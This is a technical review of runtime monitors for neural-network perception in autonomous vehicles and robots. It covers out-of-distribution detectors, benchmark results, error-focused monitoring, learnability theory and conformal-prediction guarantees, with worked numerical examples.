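Using the 50th neighbour on CIFAR-10, the nearest-neighbour detector had an average miss rate of 29%, against 38% for the Mahalanobis distance on the same network. The rates varied widely between test datasets. The Mahalanobis distance missed 9% of house numbers but 84% of the scene images in Places365. The nearest-neighbour detector missed 28% of the house numbers and 48% of the scenes, so an engineer who had tested only on house numbers would have picked the worse detector for scenes.

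Researchers in formal methods described the region in ways that allow a fast yes-or-no check. In *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns* (2018), Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka record which neurons in a layer are on and which are off, so each training image yields a pattern such as 1001. The monitor keeps a set of patterns for each class and raises an alarm if a new input's pattern is missing from the set for the predicted class. Engineers can also have it accept patterns that differ from a stored one in up to a chosen number of places. If that number is one and 1001 is stored, 1011 passes. The data structure that holds the patterns can handle about 200 neurons, so in larger layers the monitor checks only the neurons that most influence the decision. According to the review *Runtime Monitoring DNN-Based Perception* (2023), later versions dropped that structure and instead count the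 places where two patterns differ.

On-off patterns discard how strongly each neuron fires. *Outside the Box* (2019) instead records the smallest and largest value of each feature over the training images, which define a box. A single box would cover many combinations of values that never occurred, so the method splits each class into clusters, draws a box around each, and accepts an input that falls inside any box for its predicted class. *Customizable Reference Runtime Monitoring of Neural Networks using Resolution Boxes* (2021) uses boxes rather than more flexible shapes because boxes take little computation to build and check and little memory to store.

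The original check doesn't show how far outside the boxes an input lies. In *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection*, Yahiaoui, Daniel and colleagues (2026) count how many features fall outside their range in each box for the predicted class. The lowest count is the input's score. If a box allows 0 to 2, 1 to 3 and 0 to 1 for three features, an input with values 1.5, 3.4 and 1.2 has a count of 2 for that box. One stray training image can stretch a box, so Yahiaoui and colleagues suggest building the boxes without images that the network misclassifies or classifies with low confidence.

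### Scores from the input alone

Some checks ignore the network under watch. The cheapest compare simple image statistics, such as mean brightness or entropy, with their range in the training data. Entropy measures how widely the pixels spread over the available grey levels:

H = −Σ qᵢ log₂ qᵢ,

where qᵢ is the share of pixels with grey level i. A uniformly grey image has an entropy of 0 bits, and one that is half black and half white has 1 bit. A covered lens or dense fog lowers the entropy because most pixels end up with similar values. These statistics carry no information about what the image shows, so an unknown animal on a sunny road would leave them almost unchanged.

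An autoencoder is a network that compresses an image to a short code and then rebuilds the image from it. Developers train it on familiar images and use the mean squared difference between the original and rebuilt images as the score. The autoencoder should rebuild unfamiliar images badly. Hodge and colleagues report that the method is less accurate near the edge of the familiar region, and that adding a Mahalanobis distance computed on the code can help. An autoencoder may also rebuild an unfamiliar image well if the image is simple.

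A generative model estimates the probability density p(x) of images directly, so a monitor can use low density as a sign of an unfamiliar input. This score can miss unfamiliar inputs. In 2018, Nalisnick and colleagues found that models trained on CIFAR-10 photographs gave higher densities to pictures of house numbers than to the photographs themselves.

An input unlike the training data can pass a density threshold because the densest point of a distribution need not be a typical one. Take 1,000 independent quantities, each following a standard bell curve. Their joint density is highest where all of them are zero, yet almost every sample lies about √1,000 ≈ 32 units from that point. An all-zero input would therefore pass any density threshold, although it would practically never occur. Smooth, simple images can receive high density for a similar reason.

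One remedy is the likelihood ratio, log p(x) − log p₀(x), where p₀ comes from a second model that captures only general background statistics. In a comparison in *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, the ratio separated familiar from unfamiliar data better than density alone. Zhang and colleagues still left generative methods out of their benchmark because none had been shown to work at ImageNet scale and they generally did worse than detectors attached to a classifier.

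### Disagreement among several networks

Developers can train several networks for the same task, each from different random starting values, and treat disagreement among them as a warning that an input is unlike the training data. Because the networks learned from the same examples, they tend to agree on familiar inputs, but training does not force them to agree on unfamiliar ones.

One measure of disagreement between networks is the entropy of their averaged prediction minus the average entropy of their individual predictions. Suppose two networks put the probability of a pedestrian at 0.9 and 0.1. Their average is 0.5, which has an entropy of 1 bit, while each prediction alone has an entropy of 0.47 bits, so the disagreement is 0.53 bits. If both networks had output 0.5, the average would be the same but the disagreement would be 0, because both predictions would indicate an ambiguous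 image.

Ensemble members that share a gap in their training data can still agree on a wrong answer. Using different network designs makes this less likely but doesn't fill the gap. Monte Carlo dropout approximates an ensemble with less computation by running one network several times with randomly chosen neurons switched off. Hodge and colleagues consider both techniques inadequate for most safety-critical monitoring during operation, and recommend them for verification and for systems with modest safety requirements.

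### Time, memory and access

| Detector | Needs from the monitored network | Stores | Extra work per input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax, energy | Logits | A threshold | A few sums |
| Mahalanobis distance | Features | One mean per class, one covariance matrix | One distance per class |
| Nearest neighbours | Features | Features of the training images | A search through them |
| Activation patterns | On-off state of chosen neurons | A set of patterns per class | A lookup |
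| Boxes | Features | Two limits per feature and box | Two comparisons per limit pair |
| Image statistics | Nothing | A range for each statistic | One pass over the pixels |
| Autoencoder, generative model | Nothing | A second network | One run of that network |
| Ensemble | Outputs of every member | All the members | One run of each member |

If a purchased component outputs only its final answer, a monitor cannot use methods that require its logits or features. It can still use input-based checks, but these need data that represent normal operation.

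Memory is a bigger concern for nearest-neighbour detectors than for other kinds. Storing 2,048 four-byte features for each of ImageNet's roughly 1.2 million training images would take about 10 gigabytes. Studies differ on speed. Sun and colleagues found their detector about as fast as simpler ones when they used a library built for nearest-neighbour search. Zhang and colleagues timed detectors on batches of 200 images and listed the same detector among those that can take orders of magnitude longer than softmax. Neither result shows whether an alarm will always arrive in time to brake, because that requires a limit on the longest run time. Hodge and colleagues found very few papers that give run times and even fewer that consider the worst case.

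### Why object detection is harder

A classifier gives one answer per image, but an object detector, the kind of network that finds vehicles and pedestrians, draws a box around each object and labels it. The monitor must score each box separately, because a single score for the whole frame would mostly reflect the road and the sky, and a small strange object would hardly change it.

Ferreira and colleagues describe a dog crossing the road in front of a system trained on Cityscapes, a set of street scenes whose labels do not include dogs. If an object detector draws a box around the dog and labels it "pedestrian", the monitor can score that box. If the detector treats the dog as background, it draws no box for the monitor to score.

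The usual benchmark does not measure this second outcome. As *FindMeIfYouCan* (2025) explains, researchers train an object detector on BDD100k, a set of driving videos, or Pascal VOC, a set of everyday photographs. They then run it on images chosen to contain only unknown objects and count every box as wrong, whether or not it surrounds one of those objects. The AUROC measures how well the monitor sorts the boxes it receives, so it would not change if the detector overlooked half the unknown objects. *FindMeIfYouCan* adds measures from open-set detection, which also test whether the system finds the unknown objects, and groups those objects by how closely they resemble the known ones.

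A monitor can also avoid this problem by scoring locations instead of objects. *Far Away in the Deep Space* (2022) applies the nearest-neighbour method to segmentation networks, which label every part of an image. At each location, it averages the distances from the local features to the k closest features in a library built from the training set. The dog's location then gets a score even if no box surrounds it. This method takes much more computation. Comparing every location in a 64 × 128 grid with every feature in a library of 100,000 would require computing 819 million distances per frame. Another part of the system must also decide which groups of high-scoring locations are obstacles.

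### Where the benchmarks stand

OpenOOD remains the common reference for classifiers. Zhang and colleagues compared about 40 methods and separated near-OOD images, which resemble the training images, from far-OOD images such as textures. The table shows AUROC for four detectors. ASH trims the activations of a late layer before computing an energy score.

| Detector | CIFAR-10, near | ImageNet, near | ImageNet, far |
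|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax | 0.88 | 0.76 | 0.85 |
| Energy | 0.88 | 0.76 | 0.89 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.91 | 0.71 | 0.90 |
| ASH | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.96 |

No method was best on every test. Nearest neighbours beat the other three on CIFAR-10 and came last on near-OOD ImageNet images, while ASH came last on CIFAR-10 and first on those ImageNet images. In the seven years after the softmax baseline, detectors became much better at spotting obviously foreign images but gained only about 0.02 on images similar to the training data. Hodge and colleagues suggest this is because objects that differ in meaning can share a texture or shape, so their features hardly differ. ASH also lost much of its advantage when Zhang and colleagues moved it to transformers, a newer type of network, so a detector needs retesting whenever developers replace the network beneath it.

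Zhang and colleagues then added blurred, restyled and otherwise altered pictures of known objects to the familiar set. Most detectors' AUROC fell by more than 0.10, and softmax's fell from 0.76 to 0.61 on near-OOD images. Many alarms about such changes are useless to a robot. Hodge and colleagues give the example of a ground robot trained in buildings with white ceilings, which should not stop because a ceiling is black. But in Zhang and colleagues' test the classifier's accuracy also fell, from 76% to 54%, so some of the alarms may have been justified.

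Newer benchmarks go beyond everyday photographs. *Unified Multi-Layer Subspace Modeling for Cross-Domain OOD Detection* (2026) uses OpenMIBOOD (medical images) and ICONIC-444 (industrial images) alongside OpenOOD. Most methods had been tuned on ordinary photographs, so the study searched for new settings on each benchmark. A vehicle developer working with infrared or radar data would also need to tune the settings, which would require some examples of inputs unlike the training data.

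For the hardest recent test, *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026) collected 655 ImageNet validation images that show something outside all 1,000 classes, such as a Denison barb, a fish that the original labels list as an electric ray. They tested 21 detectors on eight classifiers, and the best combination missed 64% of the images at a 5% false-alarm rate. With one strong classifier and the best detector for each data set, the miss rate was 1% for a set of plant photographs, 17% for NINCO (an earlier hand-checked benchmark) and 65% for the new images.

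These images are difficult partly by design, since they had already misled the people who labelled ImageNet. They also come from the same source as the familiar images, so a detector can't exploit differences in style between sources. The founding idea remains competitive in modified form. A version of the Mahalanobis distance that first rescales features to length 1 did best on six of the eight classifiers, though its lead over the next-best detector was small.

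Vision-language models offer a different approach. They convert images and phrases into vectors that can be compared directly, so developers can list the known classes by name and add "negative labels" for things outside them. The familiarity score is

s(x) = K / (K + N),

where K adds up exp(similarity / 0.01) over the known names and N does the same over the negative labels. Suppose a fish photograph has a similarity of 0.25 to "electric ray" and 0.28 to "Denison barb", with everything else negligible. The barb's term is e³ ≈ 20 times larger, so the score is about 1/21, or 0.05, and the monitor raises an alarm. Without "Denison barb" on the list, the score would be close to 1.

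The results depended largely on which words were used as negative labels. Across eight such models, Rozumnyi and colleagues measured an average miss rate of 78% without negative labels and 75% with 5,000 words from a general dictionary. The rate fell to 59% when a language model wrote 20 close relatives of each known class, and to 14% when the list included the correct names of the foreign objects. The models can therefore tell most of these objects apart once somebody has named them, but a vehicle's developers would have to anticipate each object before the vehicle encountered it. Hodge and colleagues caution that such models learned from vast collections of web data and may already have seen the objects that a test treats as unknown.

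## Does an unfamiliar input mean a wrong output?

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detectors measure how unfamiliar an input is, but a vehicle's developers mainly need to know whether the network's output is wrong. Guérin and colleagues argue that researchers have used unfamiliarity as a stand-in for error, assuming that a network is right on familiar inputs and wrong on unfamiliar ones. But a network can detect a new kind of runway and miss a familiar one. They therefore recommend judging monitors by how well they detect out-of-model-scope (OMS) inputs, those on which the network is wrong. Researchers can score the same detector by either standard.

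### What a perfect detector would miss

Guérin and colleagues simulated a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs to see how far detecting them differs from detecting wrong outputs. The detector accepted every image from the network's usual test set and rejected every image from a foreign set. They measured its recall (the share of the network's errors that it rejected) and its precision (the share of its rejections that were errors).

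The familiar images came from CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (small photographs in 100 classes) and SVHN (house numbers). Each dataset was tested against nine foreign sets: three with new classes, three with brightened, blurred or pixelated versions of the familiar images, and three with adversarial attacks, which are tiny changes designed to make a network fail. With two network designs, the 27 foreign sets gave 54 tests.

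On new classes, the precision was always 1, because the network has no correct label to output for them. The median recall was below 0.93, so in most of these tests the perfect detector missed more than 7% of the errors, all of them on familiar images. It did worse on altered images and adversarial attacks, where it also rejected many correct outputs.

One of the classifiers shows why. It correctly labelled 93.7% of the original CIFAR-10 images, 80.4% of copies brightened by a factor of 2, and 55.2% of copies brightened by a factor of 3. Suppose a test mixes 10,000 originals with 10,000 brightened copies, and the perfect detector rejects all the copies.

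| Brightness factor | Errors on originals (missed) | Errors on copies (caught) | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 630 | 1,960 | 76% | 20% |
| 3 | 630 | 4,480 | 88% | 45% |

At a factor of 2, four out of five alarms discard a correct answer.

These figures depend on the mix of images, and unfamiliar inputs may be much rarer on the road than in a test. If 1 input in 100 showed a new class, this classifier would make about 6.2 errors on the other 99 inputs and 1 on the one from the new class. A perfect OOD detector would then catch only 14% of the errors.

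The brightened images also have no clear point at which they become "unfamiliar". The network still gets 80% of them right at a brightness factor of 2, so any cut-off is a choice. Guérin and colleagues note that, strictly speaking, only the training images are unambiguously familiar. It is usually clearer whether an answer is correct, provided someone knows the right answer.

The choice of test also affects which monitor looks best. Guérin and colleagues compared six monitors, and the rankings for detecting foreign images and for detecting errors differed. Outside the Box, the original box-based monitor, clearly had the highest recall for errors, but it showed no such advantage in detecting foreign images. The other five monitors need a threshold. Guérin and colleagues gave each the threshold that maximised its F1 score, which leaves open how a developer would find it.

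The two views also imply different training data for a monitor. One network misclassified 127 of its 50,000 training images. An OOD detector should accept these images because they are familiar, but an error monitor should not learn to accept inputs that the network gets wrong. Such images also tend to lie far from the rest of their class, which stretches the boxes. When Guérin and colleagues left them out, the mean recall of a simple version of Outside the Box rose from 0.75 to 0.77, while its precision stayed at about 0.68. The gain was small but consistent across the 54 tests.

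### What a classifier never learns

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that detectors attached to a classifier cannot reliably recognise unfamiliar inputs either. A classifier learns only what separates its classes. Detectors that use its features measure whether an input's features are far from those seen in training, and detectors that use its outputs measure whether the classifier is uncertain which known label applies. Neither measurement establishes whether the input came from a different distribution.

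Li and colleagues trained a network to classify aeroplanes, cats and trucks from CIFAR-10, reaching 95% accuracy, and then showed it dogs. The network had not needed to tell cats from dogs during training, and the features of the dogs overlapped almost entirely with those of the cats. The Mahalanobis distance separated dogs from familiar images with an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than chance.

Failures are easy to find in a network with only three classes, so Li and colleagues also tested classifiers trained on the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. For each classifier, they trained an "oracle", a linear model that learns to separate familiar from foreign images using the classifier's features. The oracle has an unfair advantage because it trains on examples from the same foreign set as the test images. Li and colleagues therefore treat its AUROC as the best that any feature-based detector could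 achieve, and call the shortfall from 1 "irreducible error". Even a very large network pretrained on internet-scale data had an irreducible error of over 0.05 on a difficult set of new classes.

"Irreducible" is somewhat too strong, because a linear oracle can only separate features with a flat boundary. If the familiar features formed a shell around the foreign ones, no flat boundary would separate the two groups, but a threshold on distance from the centre would.

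A second oracle test suggests that the features often contain useful information that a detector cannot find. Li and colleagues used foreign images to choose the directions in feature space that best distinguished them from familiar ones. This raised the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance by more than 0.10 on average. However, the best directions for one foreign set made detection worse on others, so developers could not choose the right directions without knowing which foreign inputs the vehicle would encounter.

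Detectors that use the network's outputs can instead fail to distinguish ambiguous but familiar images from unfamiliar ones. Many ImageNet photographs show several objects and have more than one valid label. The network's outputs are uncertain for these photographs, and output-based scores separated them from unfamiliar images with an AUROC of only about 0.6. *TERMon* (2026), which describes a monitor for small devices, reports a similar overlap between difficult CIFAR-10 images and images of house numbers. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, a Mahalanobis detector using eight statistics of the network's behaviour detected only 4.9% of the house numbers.

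A network is more likely to be wrong about an ambiguous photograph, so low confidence there can help catch errors. A score can therefore be bad at recognising unfamiliar images and still be a good error monitor. But dogs are a problem for both purposes, because a network trained only on aeroplanes, cats and trucks misclassifies every dog, and a monitor that uses the same features has little information to distinguish a dog from a cat.

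Li and colleagues examined several remedies:

- **Training on outliers.** Developers can train the network to be uncertain about a collection of foreign images. This improved detection of most new classes, but it lowered accuracy on altered images of known classes by over 10%, which creates more errors for a monitor to catch.
- **Adding an "anything else" class.** A network learned keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "anything else". It then handled bottles and cans well, but not hamsters and mice, which are closer to the known classes.
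- **Measuring disagreement among plausible models.** Ensembles do this. With more familiar data the models agree more, even on inputs that are as foreign as before.
- **Modelling the familiar data directly.** A better model of familiar data can be a worse detector.

Li and colleagues illustrate the last point with familiar values that follow a bell curve around 0 and foreign values that follow one around 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. A model with the correct mean of 0 treats values near 0 as most familiar, which gives an AUROC of 0.86. A model whose mean is absurdly far to the left gives 0.92, because it ranks every smaller value as more familiar. By Bayes' rule, the odds that an input x is foreign are proportional to

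p(x | foreign) / p(x | familiar).

The training data provide information about only the denominator. Any detector therefore relies on some assumption about the numerator.

### When familiar examples are enough

Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, worked out which assumptions suffice. Let R be a detector's expected error rate. OOD detection is learnable if a single procedure, given n familiar examples and no foreign ones, satisfies

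average of [R(detector it produces) − lowest R available] ≤ ε(n), where ε(n) shrinks to 0 as n grows.

The procedure must do this for every pair of familiar and foreign distributions under consideration.

Perfect detection is impossible if the distributions of familiar and foreign inputs overlap, because the same image could come from either. Even the best imperfect detector may be impossible to learn. Suppose 10% of familiar inputs and 30% of foreign inputs fall in the same region. If 1% of all inputs are foreign, accepting inputs in that region causes errors on 0.3% of all inputs, and rejecting them causes errors on 9.9%. If half of all inputs are foreign, accepting causes errors on 15% and rejecting on 5%. The better choice depends on how common foreign inputs are, which a detector can't learn from the training examples because they are the same in both cases.

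Even when familiar and foreign inputs don't overlap, a detector may fail to separate them, because a finite set of examples leaves gaps where foreign inputs might lie. A detector that accepts inputs in these gaps may accept the foreign ones, while one that rejects them may reject most familiar inputs. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, prove that if a share α of inputs is foreign, no procedure can guarantee an expected error rate below α(1 − α) in every case without overlap. With α = 0.1, that limit is 9%, compared with a 10% error rate from accepting every input.

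Garov and Chaudhuri also identify assumptions that make detection learnable, and give a rule for each.

| Assumption | Rule | Can developers fix the number of examples in advance? |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign inputs are always more than a known distance τ from familiar ones | Accept anything within τ of a training example | Yes, if the familiar region has a known maximum size |
| No overlap, and the density of familiar or foreign inputs changes at no more than a known rate | Accept small balls around the examples, or areas of high estimated density | Yes, under the same condition |
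| No overlap, and familiar inputs have a density over a region without dents or holes | Accept everything that lies between training examples | No, it depends on the distribution |

The first rule is a nearest-neighbour detector that uses only the closest example and a threshold of τ. Its guarantee holds, but developers rarely know τ, and the network trained on aeroplanes, cats and trucks left almost no gap between cats and dogs. The rule can also require billions of examples. Each example covers only a ball of radius τ, so covering a ten-dimensional cube with sides of 10τ takes at least 3.9 billion of them.

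Fang and colleagues show that detection without overlap is also learnable if the number of possible inputs is finite and the detector is flexible enough. Digital images meet the first condition, but a colour image of 224 × 224 pixels has 256¹⁵⁰⁵²⁸ possible values, so the result is of little practical help. More usefully, their theory supports detection of images that differ clearly from familiar ones in both content and style. They conclude that developers should not expect one detector to work everywhere.

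These are worst-case results. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that detectors work reasonably well in practice because real data and benchmarks have convenient properties. The theorems also give no reason to prefer error monitors to OOD detectors. In Fang and colleagues' setting, foreign inputs belong to none of the known classes, so accepting one always means accepting a wrong answer.

### The case for rejecting unfamiliar inputs

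The main practical objection to judging monitors by errors is that someone must know which outputs are wrong. Guérin and colleagues could use labelled test sets, but no one has labels for unanticipated conditions. For this reason, Dario and colleagues, who include Guérin, call the model scope "purely theoretical".

The problem affects how developers set a monitor's threshold. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?*, another study co-written by Guérin, compares thresholds tuned only on familiar images with thresholds tuned on familiar images plus examples of the threat the monitor will face, of other threats, or of both. The study points out that developers who had examples of the coming threat would normally use them to train the network itself. Even with labels, choosing the threshold with the best F1 score produced a monitor that rejected every test image in 116 of 864 experiments, because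 the tuning sets often had very unequal numbers of right and wrong answers.

Dario and colleagues propose a compromise that treats unfamiliar inputs as threats that may or may not cause a failure. They reserve the term "OOD monitor" for checks on the input itself. They classify detectors that use the network's features or outputs as OMS monitors, because an alarm could mean either that the image is unfamiliar or that the network has processed it incorrectly. The Mahalanobis distance and the energy score would move to the second group, and researchers would judge them by the errors they detect.

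Rejecting unfamiliar inputs can make sense even when most of the answers are right. Let p be the probability that an answer is wrong, M the cost of accepting a wrong answer, and F the cost of rejecting a right one. Rejection is cheaper on average when

M / F > (1 − p) / p.

For the images brightened by a factor of 2, p is 0.196 and the right-hand side is about 4. Rejecting them all is therefore worthwhile if a missed error does more than about four times as much harm as a needless rejection. That could easily be true for a landing aircraft, since discarding one camera frame does little harm and a wrong position can be disastrous.

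The same formula shows the limit of this argument. For the original images, p is 0.063 and the right-hand side is about 15. If a missed error is 100 times as bad as a false alarm, then by the formula it is better to reject familiar images too. The developers would then need a better network, or a monitor that can tell right answers from wrong ones on familiar images.

In untested conditions, p is unknown. That is itself a reason for caution, because the evidence for trusting the network came from other conditions.

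### Checking for the features behind an answer

Valentin and colleagues use "out-of-model-scope" differently, to mean an image in which the network has not detected the features that its output should be based on. Their monitor for the runway-landing network can therefore work without access to the correct output. They built it in three steps.

1. They broke the network's internal representation of each image patch into a combination of at most eight "atoms", chosen from a learned dictionary of 512.
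2. They compared how often each atom appeared in runway images from four sources. The half with the steadiest rates counted as content, such as runway edges and markings. The other half counted as style, such as a simulator's textures.
3. They trained a small classifier to distinguish image crops with a runway from crops without one, using only the presence or absence of each atom.

The classifier computes

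P(in scope) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(b + Σ βⱼaⱼ))),

where aⱼ is 1 if atom j is present and 0 otherwise. The constant b cannot be positive and the weights βⱼ cannot be negative, so the monitor leans towards rejection until it finds enough expected features. For example, if b = −2 and no weighted atom is present, the probability is 0.12. Three atoms with a weight of 1.5 each raise it to 0.92.

The monitor reached its AUROC of 0.96 with only about 34 atoms, 78% of which were content atoms. When it raises an alarm, an engineer can also look up which expected features were missing, information that a single distance score does not provide.

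Relying on the expected features does not guarantee that a network locates corners accurately. Valentin and colleagues trained one version of their network from scratch. It relied on content atoms almost as much as the pretrained version did (80% against 82%), but its mean error was 7.4 pixels instead of 4.4. The division of atoms into content and style also depends on the four image sources. If all four showed clear skies, an atom that responds to clear skies would count as content.

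### Whether the whole robot still copes

Sinha, Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics*, argue that engineers should ask whether the robot as a whole can still do its job safely, because a wrong output may be harmless and a correct one may come too late to help. They agree with Guérin and colleagues that a network can fail on rare inputs even when the distribution has not changed, and add that the network's competence depends on how the rest of the system uses its output. If a delivery drone fails to detect a distant bird of an unfamiliar species, a collision is unlikely. Failing to detect a nearby tree is much more dangerous, even if each counts as one error.

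Errors can also come in runs when conditions persist. A car's network may be trained on shuffled images from many trips and many kinds of weather, but a single trip may be entirely in fog. A planner might tolerate one missed detection but not ten in a row, so a monitor needs to distinguish occasional mistakes from a lasting problem.

A weak detector can help detect lasting problems. The monitor in *TERMon* flagged 13.6% of unfamiliar images (house numbers) and 1.03% of familiar ones, so it can't reliably judge a single image. Over 50 successive images, it would raise about seven alarms on average if all were house numbers and about half an alarm if all were familiar. Counting alarms works only if the change lasts, so a strange obstacle that appears for three frames would probably go unnoticed.

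A robot can also choose actions that keep its learned components in conditions they handle well. For example, a drone can avoid sharp manoeuvres if its learned model of flight was trained on few of them.

The system-level question is harder than the two narrower ones because the monitor has to predict the consequences of an error, sometimes using the same perception system that made the error. Sinha and colleagues describe many early methods as heuristic or impossible to verify when conditions change.

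## Can a monitor predict a safety violation with a stated error rate?

A monitor can predict violations with a stated average error rate if the system operates in conditions like those in which its developers collected data. The usual tool is conformal prediction, which sets a threshold from held-out data. It works with any forecaster or detector, including a neural network that nobody can analyse, because it uses only the component's errors on recorded cases.

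### A threshold from held-out errors

Suppose a network forecasts what the gap to the car ahead will be in two seconds. Its developers want to subtract a safety margin from the forecast so that the true gap is rarely smaller than the result. They can find a suitable margin in four steps.

1. Set aside recorded cases that played no part in training the network. These are the calibration data.
2. Give each case a score, here the forecast gap minus the actual gap. A large score means the forecast was too optimistic.
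3. Sort the k scores and choose a permitted error rate δ.
4. Take as the margin C the score with rank p = ⌈(k + 1)(1 − δ)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up.

With 99 scores and an error rate of 5%, p = 100 × 0.95 = 95, so the margin is the 95th smallest score. If that score is 3 m and the network forecasts a gap of 15 m, the monitor allows for a gap as small as 12 m.

The new case brings the number of scores to 100. If it is the same kind of case as the others, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 ranks (ignoring ties). The score therefore has a 95% probability of being among the lowest 95, which keeps it within the margin. The argument assumes exchangeability, meaning that the joint distribution of the scores does not depend on their order. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable, whatever its shape.

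An error rate of 5% requires at least 19 scores. With 18, the formula selects the 19th smallest score, which doesn't exist, so the margin is infinite and the monitor would have to raise an alarm every time.

### What the error rate covers

The 5% failure rate is an average over many draws of both the calibration data and the new case, so it isn't guaranteed for each situation separately. If 90% of trips are on motorways and the margin fails on 1% of those, it could fail on 41% of the remaining trips, in cities, and still average 5%.

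The 5% also does not apply to each calibration set. Developers usually draw one set and keep it, so if its 99 cases are unusually easy, the margin will stay too small. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses a stronger guarantee, which requires independent cases and limits the chance that the margin is too small. To be 95% sure that a margin from 99 cases fails at most 5% of the time, developers have to use the 98th smallest score, a rank calculated from the binomial distribution, instead of the 95th.

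### Accumulating evidence over successive frames

Conformal prediction can also test whether camera images resemble the training data. *Real-time out-of-distribution detection in cyber-physical systems with learning-enabled components* (Cai and Koutsoukos, 2022) converts each frame's score into a p-value, the share of calibration scores at least as large. If 20 of 2,040 calibration images score at least as high as the new frame, its p-value is about 0.01.

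For exchangeable images, p-values spread evenly between 0 and 1. An alarm at every p-value below 0.01 would therefore reject 1% of familiar frames, too many for a camera that delivers 20 per second. Cai and Koutsoukos instead combine several p-values into one number:

M = ∫₀¹ ∏ᵢ ε pᵢ^(ε−1) dε.

For a fixed ε of 0.5, each p-value multiplies the product by 0.5/√p. A p-value of 0.25 leaves the product unchanged, and one of 0.01 multiplies it by 5. Ten frames at 0.01 give a product of almost ten million, while one frame at 0.01 and nine at 0.64 give only 0.07. The integral averages over all values of ε, so developers don't have to pick one. If the p-values are independent and evenly spread between 0 and 1, M averages 1 and has at most a 1% chance of exceeding 100 at any given moment.

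Cai and Koutsoukos tested two detectors on a simulated emergency brake. A car travelling at 90 to 100 km/h approaches a stationary car about 100 m ahead. A network estimates the distance from camera images, and a learned controller brakes. The network was trained on images with a rain setting of 0 to 20 out of 100. In 92 of 200 test runs, the rain rose past 20. The rain affected the camera images but not the tyres' grip. Even so, in one run the distance estimate was wrong by almost 9 m and the cars collided.

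The faster detector uses a second network, trained to map familiar images close to a fixed point. An image's score is its distance from that point, and M covers a sliding window of recent frames. With a window of 10 frames and a suitable threshold, this detector caught all 92 rainy runs and raised no false alarm in the other 108. The average delay was 18 frames, or 0.9 seconds, in which a car at 97 km/h travels 24 m. A window of 20 frames cut the delay to 13 frames. The delay starts when the rain passes 20. Distance estimates are still good then, so a delay of this length may be harmless.

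The other detector compares each frame with several reconstructions by an autoencoder and keeps a running total of the evidence. Its average delay was 18 to 24 frames and was longest when the detector gave more weight to the parts of the image that influence the distance estimate. With 20 reconstructions, it took 65 milliseconds to process each frame, longer than the 50 milliseconds between frames.

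These results have no conformal guarantee. Cai and Koutsoukos acknowledge that the p-values of successive frames aren't independent, because the frames look alike. They chose the thresholds by searching for settings with few false alarms and short delays, apparently on the same runs they report. The 108 familiar runs last about seven seconds each, which is only 13 minutes of driving in total.

In another simulation, attackers painted black lines on the road to mislead a self-driving car. The detectors raised an alarm in all 105 attacks, but only 69 ended in a crash. To predict crashes, an engineer has to forecast what the vehicle will do.

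### Forecasting a broken rule

*Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification* (Lindemann, Qin and colleagues, 2022) forecasts whether a system will break a rule written in signal temporal logic (STL). A robustness value gives the margin by which the rule holds. A neural network predicts the rest of the trajectory from the part observed so far. The exchangeability assumption is plausible because each calibration item is a whole recorded run, and separate runs can be independent even though the moments within a run are not.

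The direct method scores each calibration run by its predicted robustness minus its actual robustness, and computes the conformal margin C from these scores. The monitor accepts a new run if its predicted robustness exceeds C.

The indirect method puts a margin around each forecast value. Suppose the rule is that the gap must stay at 10 m or more for three seconds, and the network forecasts gaps of 14, 13 and 12 m. If the conformal margins for the three seconds are 1, 2 and 3 m, the worst cases are 13, 11 and 9 m. The last is below 10 m, so the monitor raises an alarm and can identify the third second as the problem. The direct method compares the predicted robustness, 2 m, with a single margin. If that margin were 1.5 m, the direct method would accept the same run.

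The indirect method is more conservative because all its margins must hold at once. Lindemann and colleagues divide the permitted error rate by the number of forecast steps. For 200 steps and a total of 5%, each step gets 0.025%, which requires at least 3,999 calibration runs. *Robust Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification under Distribution Shift* (Zhao, Hoxha and colleagues, 2023) later avoided this division by scaling the forecast errors at each step to a comparable size and scoring each run by its largest scaled error.

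Lindemann and colleagues tested the direct method on a simulated F-16 fighter, under the rule that it stay above 750 m for the next two seconds. The actual robustness was within the margin in 96 of 100 test runs, against a target of 95%. For two lane-keeping controllers in a driving simulator, each tested with two rules, it was within the margin in 92 to 98 of 100 runs. The low of 92 is within the normal variation for 200 calibration runs and 100 test runs.

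The guarantee limits the share of all runs that the monitor accepts and that then break the rule. If only 2% of runs break the rule, a monitor that never raises an alarm already meets a 5% limit. If the monitor accepts only 10% of runs, half of those could break the rule without exceeding the limit. To limit the share of violations missed, developers can calibrate on violating runs alone, but for a 5% rate they need at least 19 of them, and more for a useful margin. The guarantee doesn't limit false alarms. It also covers only a single check, made at a time fixed in advance, so a monitor that repeats the check throughout a run has more chances to be wrong.

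### When operation differs from calibration

If conditions change after calibration, new scores no longer come from the same distribution as the old ones, and the counting argument fails. Robust conformal prediction restores the guarantee by assuming a limit on how far the distribution shifts. Zhao and colleagues express this limit as a statistical distance, such as the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event.

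If this distance is at most 2%, a score that exceeds the threshold in 3% of calibration cases will exceed it in at most 5% of cases in operation. To keep the error rate at 5% with 99 calibration scores, developers therefore set the threshold at the 97th smallest score instead of the 95th. For a distance of 4%, they need the 99th. At 5%, no finite threshold works, because the change alone could produce the full 5% error rate.

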